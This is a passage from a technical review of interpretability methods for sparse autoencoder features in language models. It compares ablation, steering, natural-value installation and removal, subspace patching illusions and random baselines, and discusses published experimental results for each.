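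The probe seems worse than chance because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive at the last token. When the probe and the gradient both predicted a noticeable effect, they agreed on its sign for about two-thirds of the feature–task pairs. Giving the probe the feature's average over the whole prompt nearly eliminated the predictions of no change. But the probe still disagreed with the gradient about the sign for 16–54% of pairs, so leaving out earlier tokens explained only part of the disagreement.

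An example from Gemma-2-9B shows that a top-ranked feature can have less effect than a lower-ranked one. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method that ranks features from observed activity had selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed the probability only to 0.353, even though the edit was four times as large as the edit for the 23rd. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of "Turkish". The gradient predicted both effects closely.

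Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required a case favourable to their method. The example illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is. The same two ablations had smaller effects on similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy.

Gradients can help choose which features to ablate, but they do not show that the SAE has found the right features. In the rotated-axes example, the gradient exactly predicted the effect of removing each recovered component, even though both components were mixtures. Guo and colleagues likewise treat it as a broader question whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour or is the only mechanism behind it.

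### Why an important feature may seem unimportant

Ablating a feature may have little effect because the SAE has divided one signal among several features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examined pairs of features with closely aligned decoder directions, which add nearly the same thing to the activations. In 21.5% of the pairs, the two features fired on largely separate tokens, and in 15.3%, one fired mostly on tokens where the other also fired. Removing only one feature from such a pair can leave much of the signal in place.

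*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports an example from GPT-2, using the same kind of task as the sentence about Juana and Kristi. Each feature responded to a particular name as the right answer. Ablating one feature lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 when that feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. The lead is measured in logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The features contributed to the answer, but the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts after the researchers ablated fifteen of them at once.

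The signal may also be present at other tokens. A model can copy information from one token to later ones, so ablating a feature at the last token may leave earlier copies intact or miss the feature altogether. Guo and colleagues predicted a noticeable effect for 548 feature–task pairs, but in 213 of them the feature never fired at the last token, so ablating it there would have changed nothing.

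Finally, later parts of the model may compensate for a feature that has been switched off, an effect called self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues trace the early work on it. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described layers compensating for one another in Chinchilla 7B and named this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, and partly to a small number of neurons that counteract the removal. They doubted that a single mechanism explained all self-repair.

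*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the same name task. Attention heads move information between tokens, and three of GPT-2's heads normally help it write the right name. Ablating all three changed the right name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual ablations.

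Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by any measurement of single components in the intact model. They therefore remove the main heads first, then look for other heads whose ablation now has a larger effect. This method ranked a backup above an ordinary head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, the method no longer found the backups.

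Ahmad and colleagues dispute that the compensating parts are dormant. In four language models, they studied 81 neurons and other small components downstream of the neurons that carried most of the true-or-false signal. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights, which oppose the signal even without an intervention. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like repair. On the name task in GPT-2, they found that seven of the ten heads their method could reach were also counterweights.

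The two accounts give different reasons for a small effect. Suppose a component adds 3 to the output and a counterweight always subtracts half of whatever the component adds. Removing the component lowers the output by 1.5, which is its net contribution. If a dormant backup instead supplies the missing 3, the output does not change, even though the component supplied the full 3 in the ordinary run. The measured effect is seriously misleading about the mechanism only in this second case.

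Neither study tested SAE features, and Ahmad and colleagues mainly examined one kind of judgement at one token. But the effects of editing an SAE feature pass through the same kinds of later components, so the edit could trigger either response.

A feature may also be short-lived. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer partly reverses what the previous one added in five of the seven model families they examined. The additions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 in runs without ablation. Ablating a feature that one layer writes and the next mostly erases would therefore have little effect, even if the SAE had recovered it accurately.

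A researcher who finds no effect can test some of these explanations by ablating similar features together at every token where they fire. The researcher can also prevent later components from responding to the ablation. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the suspected backups at their original outputs, the correct name's lead fell sharply.

### Sudden silencing in animals

Neuroscientists face similar problems when they silence or destroy part of a brain. According to *Methods matter*, destroying either of two areas that can start rapid eye movements gives a monkey only temporary difficulty, but destroying both causes a lasting deficit. If researchers had tested each area alone, neither would have seemed essential, just as the main heads in GPT-2 did not seem essential when only they were removed.

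Compensation in a brain can also be almost immediate. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues silenced hippocampal neurons that had been active in a place where mice received cocaine. A different, previously quiet group of neurons then became active. Silencing can also be incomplete, and *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* warns that a surviving portion of the target area can be enough for some aspects of the behaviour, much as one part of a split SAE feature can be.

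Other animal experiments show the opposite error, in which silencing an area has a large effect on a behaviour that does not need it. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes cases in which suddenly silencing a motor or sensory area severely disrupted behaviour, while animals with permanent damage to that area were unaffected or recovered within days. In one songbird study, silencing a region disrupted activity in a downstream area, and the bird's behaviour recovered once that area had adjusted. Otchy and colleagues (2015) is a standard reference for differences between short and long interventions, and Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) reviewed how hard these experiments are to interpret when a function is spread across a large network.

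Ablating an SAE feature is like sudden silencing because the model's weights stay fixed, so its later layers cannot adapt. A large effect could mean that those layers normally use the feature, or that the edit gave them activations they cannot process properly. The nearest equivalent to waiting for an animal to recover would be retraining the model with the feature removed. Recovery would be ambiguous, as it is in animals, because the feature might never have been directly involved or the model might have learned to do the same job another way.

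### What a large effect leaves open

Hoang and colleagues show that a feature can matter to a behaviour without having the same effect each time. They studied three SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Four of their tasks required the model to use something in the prompt, for example by copying a word that followed an earlier phrase or applying a rule about invented categories. For each task, they chose features active on at least 90% of the examples and ablated them together.

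Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. In one word-classification task, removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average, so it is unlikely that removing any nine active features would have lowered accuracy as much. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not show that all of the first nine features were necessary.

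Hoang and colleagues then ablated each feature separately in up to 64 contexts. Each ablation changed the score of every possible next token, and they treated the list of changes as a direction. If a feature always promoted and suppressed the same tokens in the same proportions, any two of its directions would have a cosine of 1.

Such consistency was rare. Only three of the 239 features from the four prompt-based tasks had effects that mostly pointed in one direction. Another three had effects that stayed within a few dimensions, and 74 had diffuse effects. The remaining 159 did not fit any pattern Hoang and colleagues tested for.

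They also examined features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data had effects that mostly pointed in one direction. This is fewer than one might expect, since the feature for France should be about France in any sentence. Between 14% and 36% of the features had some simpler structure, depending on the SAE, but it usually involved several directions.

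A change in a feature's effect between prompts is not evidence that the feature lies outside the mechanism. A feature that helps copy words should affect "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its effects would look inconsistent in a list of token scores but consistent if we measured the score of whichever word the model should copy. The results do count against claiming that a feature "promotes" a particular word in general after ablating it in only a few prompts. Hoang and colleagues studied one layer of one model, and their labels depend on thresholds they chose, so the exact proportions may not carry over to other models.

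The effects of separate edits do not simply add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) predicted the effect of steering several features at once from the effects of steering each alone. The predictions were poor, but improved considerably when they included interactions between pairs of features.

Most of the effect of ablating a feature may come from only part of its contribution to the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split each feature's contribution into a part along the activations' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, and a part perpendicular to it. For the 50 features with the largest ablation effects in each of nine models, removing only the perpendicular parts produced between 71% and 107% of the summed effects of removing the whole features. In Gemma-2-2B, removing only the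 parts along the principal component slightly improved the model's predictions. An analyst who ablated only whole features would have attributed the effect to the entire contribution, when most of it came from the perpendicular part.

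## Steering features, and setting them to values they take naturally

Unlike ablation, steering works even where a feature is inactive, and researchers can choose its strength. However, they usually choose large strengths, which may make the model behave in ways it never would in ordinary use. They can avoid much of this problem by setting the feature to a value it has on another natural input.

### How far steering moves a feature

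Adding α times an SAE feature's decoder direction d raises the feature's reading by αg before the SAE applies its threshold, where g = wᵀd and w is the feature's filter. This rise is usually not exactly α, because the encoder and decoder are not matched.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured a g of about 0.28 for a feature of Gemma 2 2B that responds to names the model does not recognise. At that g, an α of 400 raises the feature's reading by about 113. Earlier researchers had steered this feature with an α of 400 to 550, roughly twice the length of the activation vector they were adding it to. On 400 ordinary questions about unfamiliar names, the median reading without steering was 4.8 and the highest was 31.7. Steering with an α of 400 raised the median to 117.8, nearly four times that maximum.

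Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, scale the steering strength to each feature. They find the feature's highest value m in their data, then add or subtract 2m times its decoder direction d at every token. The feature normally contributes between 0 and m times d. Positive steering raises this multiple to between 2m and 3m, and negative steering lowers it to between −2m and −m, so both are always outside the natural range. They chose such strong settings to make the effects easy to see in the generated text.

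### The case for steering

Danilov and colleagues studied how Gemma-3-4B represents whether the speaker is the default assistant, a character it has been told to play, or a character in a story. They steered each candidate feature in both directions on 12 prompts, and another language model judged the 72 resulting texts.

The researchers prefer steering because ablation often misses a feature's role when the feature is split or other tokens carry copies of the same information. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew was tied to it. Steering avoids this problem because it adds to the signal instead of removing one of its carriers. Steering in both directions can also reveal unexpected opposites. Eleven features that made the text more literary when the researchers added them made the model sound like an assistant when they subtracted them.

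Steering a feature can change a model's output whether or not the feature normally affects it. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever *a* + *b* + *c* is at least 1. On ordinary inputs, *a* and *b* are either both 1 or both 0, and *c* is always 0. Ablating *a* never changes the answer, because when *a* is 1, *b* is also 1 and is enough to produce a "yes". Adding 1 to *a* when both are 0 does change the answer, so steering detects a contributor that ablation misses. But adding 1 to *c* also produces a "yes", even though *c* never contributes to the answer on ordinary inputs.

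Danilov and colleagues compared their features with 50 random directions in each of three layers. They required an effect to appear in at least 10 of 12 texts in at least two groups, and 36, 30 and 20 of the 50 random directions passed in the three layers respectively. A consistent change in the text is therefore weak evidence on its own. The kind of change is more informative. Of the 529 selected features, 15 brought out the assistant, but none of the 86 random directions that passed did. If random directions had this effect at the same rate as the selected features in their layer, the chance of seeing none would be about 3%.

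They acknowledge that their steering takes the model outside its usual activity, so they interpret the direction and consistency of an effect rather than its size. This is reasonable for describing what a feature can do, but it does not show what the feature does at its ordinary values.

### One feature at natural and extreme values

Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found the feature for unrecognised names in a study of films, songs, cities and basketball players. They counted an entity as known if Gemma 2 2B completed at least two facts about it correctly, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They looked for features whose firing separated the two groups. Steering with the "unknown entity" feature made the instruction-tuned model decline to answer almost every question about unknown entities.

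Che and Li reproduced the steering on 400 such questions. They applied it with an α of 400 from the last token of the entity's name to the end of the prompt. Abstention, meaning a response with no substantive answer, rose from 33% to 79%. The size of the effect depends partly on scoring. They had a language model label the responses, but the original method of matching set phrases would have put the abstention rate under steering at 92%.

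They then asked 400 new questions and set the feature to a fixed value at the last token of the name only.

| Condition | Reading | Abstention | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | Median 4.8 | 37.0% | – |
| Natural target | 15.5 | 38.5% | +1.5 (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2) |
| High target | 117.8 | 49.0% | +12.0 |

The natural target was the 95th percentile of the feature's values on a separate set of questions. The high target was the feature value that the published steering produces. Only setting the feature to the high target clearly changed the model's behaviour.

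The natural edit was about three and a half times as large as the change it was meant to imitate. Moving the reading from 4.8 to 15.5 required adding about 38 times the decoder direction, because each unit added raises the reading by only 0.28. In the SAE's own reconstruction, the same increase would add only 10.7 times the direction.

Intervening at only one token may have mattered more. The high target raised abstention by 12 points, while steering that reached the same reading at the name but continued to the end of the prompt raised it by 46. Setting natural values at all those tokens might also have a larger effect, but this experiment did not test that.

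Edits at one token can still work. Che and Li fitted a direction to the difference between prompts that told the model to answer and prompts that told it to refuse. Setting the activations at one token to their average refusal value along this direction raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts. Setting them to the average answering value instead lowered refusals by only 6 points. Removing the direction at every layer and token lowered refusals by 45 points, so an edit at one token can greatly understate a direction's contribution.

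A second published feature responds to entities that the model does know. Che and Li tested it with pairs of questions that used a common and a rare name for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying all the activations at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6). The activations at the name therefore carried most of the advantage, but this feature carried little or none of it.

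### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li build a more general test from pairs of natural inputs. The target input c₁ shows more of the behaviour than the comparison input c₀. The feature's natural values on the two inputs are Z₁ and Z₀, and Y(c, z) is the behaviour on input c when the researcher sets the feature to z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the unedited inputs:

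Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input, and removal does the reverse. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the natural contrast:

installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

An installation score of 1 means that the feature's natural value reproduces the target's average behaviour.

Downstream rescue starts with an edit at an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour on the target input. The researcher leaves this edit in place and restores the feature to its natural value later in the model. If Y_U is the behaviour after the early edit and Y_UR is the behaviour after restoration as well, then

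rescue = E[Y_UR − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

This is the share of the early edit's effect that the restored feature reverses.

Che and Li use these tests to separate three claims that researchers often run together.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Changing the feature can change the behaviour | Steering, reported with the value it reaches |
| Sufficiency | The feature's natural value can produce the behaviour | Installation |
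| Use | The model's ordinary behaviour depends on the feature | Removal or rescue |

Control is useful even without the other two, but it doesn't require a real feature. A well-chosen prompt also controls a model, and simple baselines sometimes steer better than SAE features do.

Tests of sufficiency and use can give opposite results. Suppose a behaviour occurs if signal *a* or signal *b* is present, and both are present on the target input. Installing *a* into an input with neither signal produces the behaviour, so installation scores 1. Removing *a* from the target changes nothing, because *b* is still present, so removal scores 0. If the behaviour instead needs both signals, installing *a* alone scores 0 and removing it scores 1. Since removal and rescue can each miss a feature that the model uses, Che and Li take the larger of the two scores as their measure of use.

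### Results for five representations

Che and Li applied the tests to the two published entity features and to three other representations. Two of these three were directions, one in Gemma 2 2B and one in Llama 3.1 8B, each fitted as the difference between average activations for known and unknown entities. The third was a set of 147 SAE features in the very small language model Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues (2025) had identified these features as helping the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses".

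| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Agreement feature set, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The Llama figures come from 400 pairs. The model abstained on 120 questions about known entities and 299 about unknown ones, a natural contrast of 179. Installing the direction's value raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, or 0.89 of the contrast (160/179). Removal lowered abstentions on unknown entities only from 299 to 287, or 0.07 of the contrast (12/179). An edit at an earlier layer lowered the 299 abstentions to 249, and restoring the direction raised them to 262, recovering 13 of the 50 lost, or 0.26.

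This pattern resembles the case in which either of two signals is enough. The direction's value can make Llama abstain, but removing it at one token has little effect, perhaps because other tokens carry the same information or later layers compensate. Gemma's direction looks more like one of several signals that the model needs together. Neither explanation is established, because Che and Li did not find the other signals. Gemma's low rescue score also shows that the early edit acted mostly through other routes.

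The scores for the published features are low, but they are imprecise because they come from only 148 pairs. The 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.34 for installing the unknown-entity feature and from 0 to 0.39 for removing the known-entity feature. These results are strong evidence against the claim that either feature accounts for most of the difference in abstention, but they are compatible with any contribution from none to about a third.

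By contrast, the agreement features passed every test. Che and Li used new nouns because the published test examples had reused the words Marks and colleagues used to identify the features. Across 232 pairs, the singular verb's score minus the plural verb's averaged −3.21 logits on plural subjects and 4.10 on singular ones. Installation raised the average on plural subjects to 3.71. Random feature sets of the same size and firing rate moved the difference by only 0.28 to 0.65.

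This test was also easier to pass. The researchers edited 147 features together, after each of the model's six layers, at the noun. The model predicts the verb from that token, so few paths for information about number bypassed the edit. The entity tests changed one feature or direction in one layer, at a token the model had processed before it began to answer. The high rescue score also concerns a small effect, because the early edit had lowered the score difference by only 1.21 logits, about a sixth of the natural contrast. The experiment is good evidence that the set as a whole carries grammatical number, but it does not show that each of the 147 features is a separate mechanism.

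### Two ways to write the same values

Che and Li edited the model's agreement features in two ways. The decoder update adds each feature's decoder direction, multiplied by the requested change in its value. Because the features overlap, re-encoding the edited activations does not return exactly the requested values. The encoder-constrained update is a change to the activations found by searching for one that makes the encoder return those values almost exactly.

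| | Decoder update | Encoder-constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| Worst average error in the installed values | 0.21 | 0.0000003 |
| Installation | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Removal | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Rescue | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Average error in the verb score difference after installation | 0.60 logits | 1.48 logits |

One update matched the requested values far more closely than the other but reproduced the behaviour less well. Counting correct verbs would not have revealed this difference, because the model preferred the right verb on 229 of 232 pairs with the decoder update and on 230 with the other. Removal results were about the same for both updates.

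This happens because later layers take the activations as input, not the encoder's output. Suppose the activations are (0, 0) on the comparison input and (2, 0) on the target, and later layers use only the first number. The feature's pattern is (1, 0) and its filter is (0.8, 0.6), so the encoder's natural outputs are 0 and 1.6. The decoder update adds 1.6 times the pattern, which gives (1.6, 0). The encoder's output is then 1.28, below the intended 1.6, but later layers receive 80% of the natural difference between the two inputs.

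The smallest change that makes the encoder read exactly 1.6 gives (1.28, 0.96). Later layers receive only 64% of the difference. The edit also changes the second number, which was zero on both inputs, to 0.96, and another part of a real model might respond to that.

Setting a feature to its natural value is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher also states the update rule. For the single entity features, Che and Li used another rule, which writes along the decoder direction but divides the requested change by g. In the example, this rule would give (2, 0) and match both the reading and the behaviour, but only because the two inputs differ along the pattern and nowhere else.

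### The subspace patching illusion

Setting a direction to a value it takes naturally can still put the model in an unnatural state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can make a direction look like a mechanism. The paper is about patching, which, like installation and removal, copies the value along a direction from one input's activations into another's.

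Their smallest example is a network that outputs whatever number x it receives. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second could change the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

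| What we patch | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the last direction works as well as patching the unit that carries the signal. The value along this direction differs between the inputs only because the first unit differs, but the patch spreads that difference over both the first and second units. This switches on the second unit, which is otherwise silent. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

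A component can stay within its natural range while the whole state goes off-manifold. The value we copied along the direction, 5/√2, is its natural value on the input 5, but no input can produce the state (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is always zero.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, on the same kind of name task as the Juana and Kristi sentence. They looked inside a feed-forward block, a part of each layer that processes one token at a time. This block has 3,072 internal activations but passes only 768 numbers to the rest of the model, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect. They trained a direction so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places.

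Patching this direction reduced the right name's lead by 47% on average. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output shrank that reduction to 13.5%. Patching the entire block slightly increased the lead. A direction trained after the block's weights were replaced with random numbers had an even stronger effect, which suggests that training a direction can create such effects where the model has learned nothing relevant.

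A direction in the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to, passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the lead by 141%, so the model now preferred the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 128% after the researchers removed the part of the direction that three important attention heads ignore. Patching the whole residual stream reduced the lead by 124%.

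### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the check for an illusion can also reject a genuine direction. They apply the check to the small network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier of the signal. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the second part alone changes it only to 1.8. Only 20% of the effect survives, so the genuine direction looks like an illusion.

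This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching a subspace normally requires, the output becomes 5 and the third unit passes. But the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way as the third unit's. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than the genuine one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the part of the block that affects the rest of the model has 768 dimensions instead of one.

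They also argue that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patching the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of examples, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component that moves the scores halfway can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

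Makelov and colleagues also reported illusory directions for recalling facts, such as which city contains the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the other input's answer, and probably would not work for new facts. This objection does not apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentences.

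The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and also found a strong effect in the residual stream and almost none in the feed-forward block. The groups disagree mainly about whether an unused direction that works when patched should be called an illusion. Wu and colleagues see it as a fact about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that the small network has another description, with rotated axes, in which the illusory direction carries the signal, but they reject the equivalent description of GPT-2 because it would mix activations from parts of the model that appear to have different functions.

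For a claim about mechanism, the state that the patch creates matters more than the label. A patch that depends on activity the model never produces shows what the model would do in that state, but it is poor evidence of how the model normally reaches its answer, whichever axes we prefer.

An edit's direction can combine a signal that does not affect the relevant parts of the model with one that is usually inactive. Che and Li think their edits are less exposed to this risk because they act on the residual stream. At a given token, everything that earlier layers have computed must pass through that stream, and Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that left all the later parts of GPT-2 unaffected. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, since a signal could still affect some later parts but not the relevant ones. Che and Li accept that natural feature values need not produce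 a natural overall state.

### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost never produces activations that a text prompt could also produce. Prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can be listed one by one, and each gives only a few points in a continuous space of activations. Adding a vector to one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The result holds for random vectors and for vectors computed as a difference of averages. Even if someone chose a vector to force a match at one token, the activations would almost certainly differ at the next.

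The proof assumes a smooth activation function and ordinary training from random starting weights, and it does not cover computer rounding. Mishra and colleagues therefore also searched for matching prompts in three models with up to about a billion parameters. Their search recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they took the nearest available tokens instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and running it gave unsteered behaviour. The search considered only prompts of the same length, so it could not rule out a longer matching prompt.

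An exact match is a very strict standard. The proof applies to a push of any size, and the same reasoning suggests that setting a feature to a value it takes naturally will also produce an unreachable state. The standard therefore can't be used to distinguish harmless edits from disruptive ones. For that, researchers need to know how far the edited state is from natural ones and whether later layers respond to the difference. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work.

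### Predicting side effects

Side effects bear on Woodward's requirement that an intervention affect the outcome only through its target. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asks whether researchers can predict these side effects without steering. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, adding the decoder direction at the last token with a coefficient of just 1.

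Duan measures two properties of each feature. Stability is how consistently steering the feature changes the scores of possible next tokens. Duan calculates the absolute cosine between each context's list of score changes and the average list, then averages the results. Collateral spread is the number of later SAE features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the token scores.

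Simple measurements of the unsteered features predicted both properties better than how often or how strongly the features fire. In GPT-2, the best predictor was how closely a feature's decoder direction aligned with its neighbours. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor of collateral spread was how strongly the direction would affect the next-token scores if applied to them directly.

Duan then used the predictions to choose features that should steer cleanly and tested them in new contexts. In GPT-2, these features were more stable than features with poor predicted scores (0.61 against 0.54) and had less collateral spread (3.5 against 4.0). In Llama, only the collateral spread was clearly better (0.21 against 0.28). In Gemma-2-2B, the features predicted to steer cleanly were, if anything, less stable.

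Steering for one behaviour can also change others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering for each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so steering for one behaviour could change a second more than steering for the second changed the first. Similarity between the behaviours could not explain this pattern, but the model's unsteered activations predicted the direction of the effects much better than simple baselines did.

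These forecasts can help researchers choose a feature that, when steered, changes little besides its target. They do not show whether the model uses the feature, because steering a normally inactive direction could also have a stable and narrow effect. Duan's measure of collateral spread also relies on a second SAE, so it will miss any change that SAE does not represent.

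## Repeating the intervention with a rival or random decomposition

A successful intervention is evidence for a decomposition over its rivals only if the rivals would have done worse on the same test. Suppose editing a real mechanism passes some test 90% of the time. If editing a random direction passes 10% of the time, a pass multiplies by nine the odds that the edited component is a mechanism rather than a random direction. If random directions pass 72% of the time, as they did in one layer when Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.25.

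When a rival decomposition also passes, either the test is too easy or the rival has captured some of the same mechanism. Rotated axes pass because they carry the same information as the original ones. A random rival makes the result easier to interpret because it contains no information about the system, but it still needs a fair chance of passing, which the randomly chosen neurons in the mouse experiment did not have.

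### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues first tried SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation vector was the sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. Every SAE also had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so its settings matched the data.

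When all the true features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine above 0.8 with any decoder direction. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK allows exactly the same number of active features on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. TopK's success shows the activations contained enough information to identify the features, so the other three types failed for some other reason.

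In a more realistic version, some features were active on about 6% of inputs and others on only a few in a million. All four SAE types now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of which were among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for almost 60% of all activations, so an SAE loses little by leaving out the rest.

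The true features in this test were independent of one another, which is unlikely in a language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. They also ran the four types on a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again did best. But its advantage did not hold on real activations, where partly random versions of TopK stayed competitive with the trained one.

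### What the RAVEL score rewards

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues needed another test for real activations. For their causal test, they used a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced in *RAVEL* (2024). For example, when the prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher copies chosen component values from a sentence about Tokyo into the model's activations at "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer to "Asia" but does not change its answer to a prompt about which language people in Paris speak.

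The cause score is the proportion of trials in which the targeted attribute changes to the other city's value. The isolation score is the proportion in which the other attributes stay the same. RAVEL averages them:

score = (cause + isolation) / 2

Only selective edits score much higher than 0.5. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because its cause score is 0 and its isolation score is 1. An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would also score 0.5.

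Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2 7B. The figures below are for entities they had not used to fit the methods.

| Method | How it finds the directions to edit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Copies all the activations at the entity's last token | 40.5% |
| Principal component analysis | Finds the axes of greatest variance | 39.5% |
| SAE | Reconstructs activations from a few active features | 48.6% |
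| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Trains directions so that copying them changes the attribute | 56.5% |
| Multi-task DAS | Also trains them to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% |

The SAE scored slightly lower than an edit that does nothing would score under the formula. The two DAS methods had an advantage over the SAE because they were trained on interventions. All five supervised methods in the study had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Methods with different objectives failed on the same pairs, so the model itself probably entangles those attributes.

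SAE features come without labels, so researchers have to choose which ones to copy. Huang and colleagues used a linear classifier. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of SAE tests, instead trains a mask that selects features to transfer, and Korznikov and colleagues followed this approach. Part of any success is therefore due to the mask. Because there are tens of thousands of directions to choose from, training the mask may select a useful group even from a dictionary unrelated to the model's own features.

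SAEs also score higher with more than 400 active features, far above the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that stricter sparsity packs several concepts into one feature. Stricter sparsity may also leave fewer features available to the mask.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by holding part of an SAE at or near random values while the rest trained normally:

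- The frozen decoder has fixed random patterns, and its encoder learns when to use them.
- The frozen encoder has fixed random filters, and its patterns and thresholds learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random patterns that can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. The results are averages over three BatchTopK training runs with 160 active features.

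| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of classifying a concept from one feature | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |

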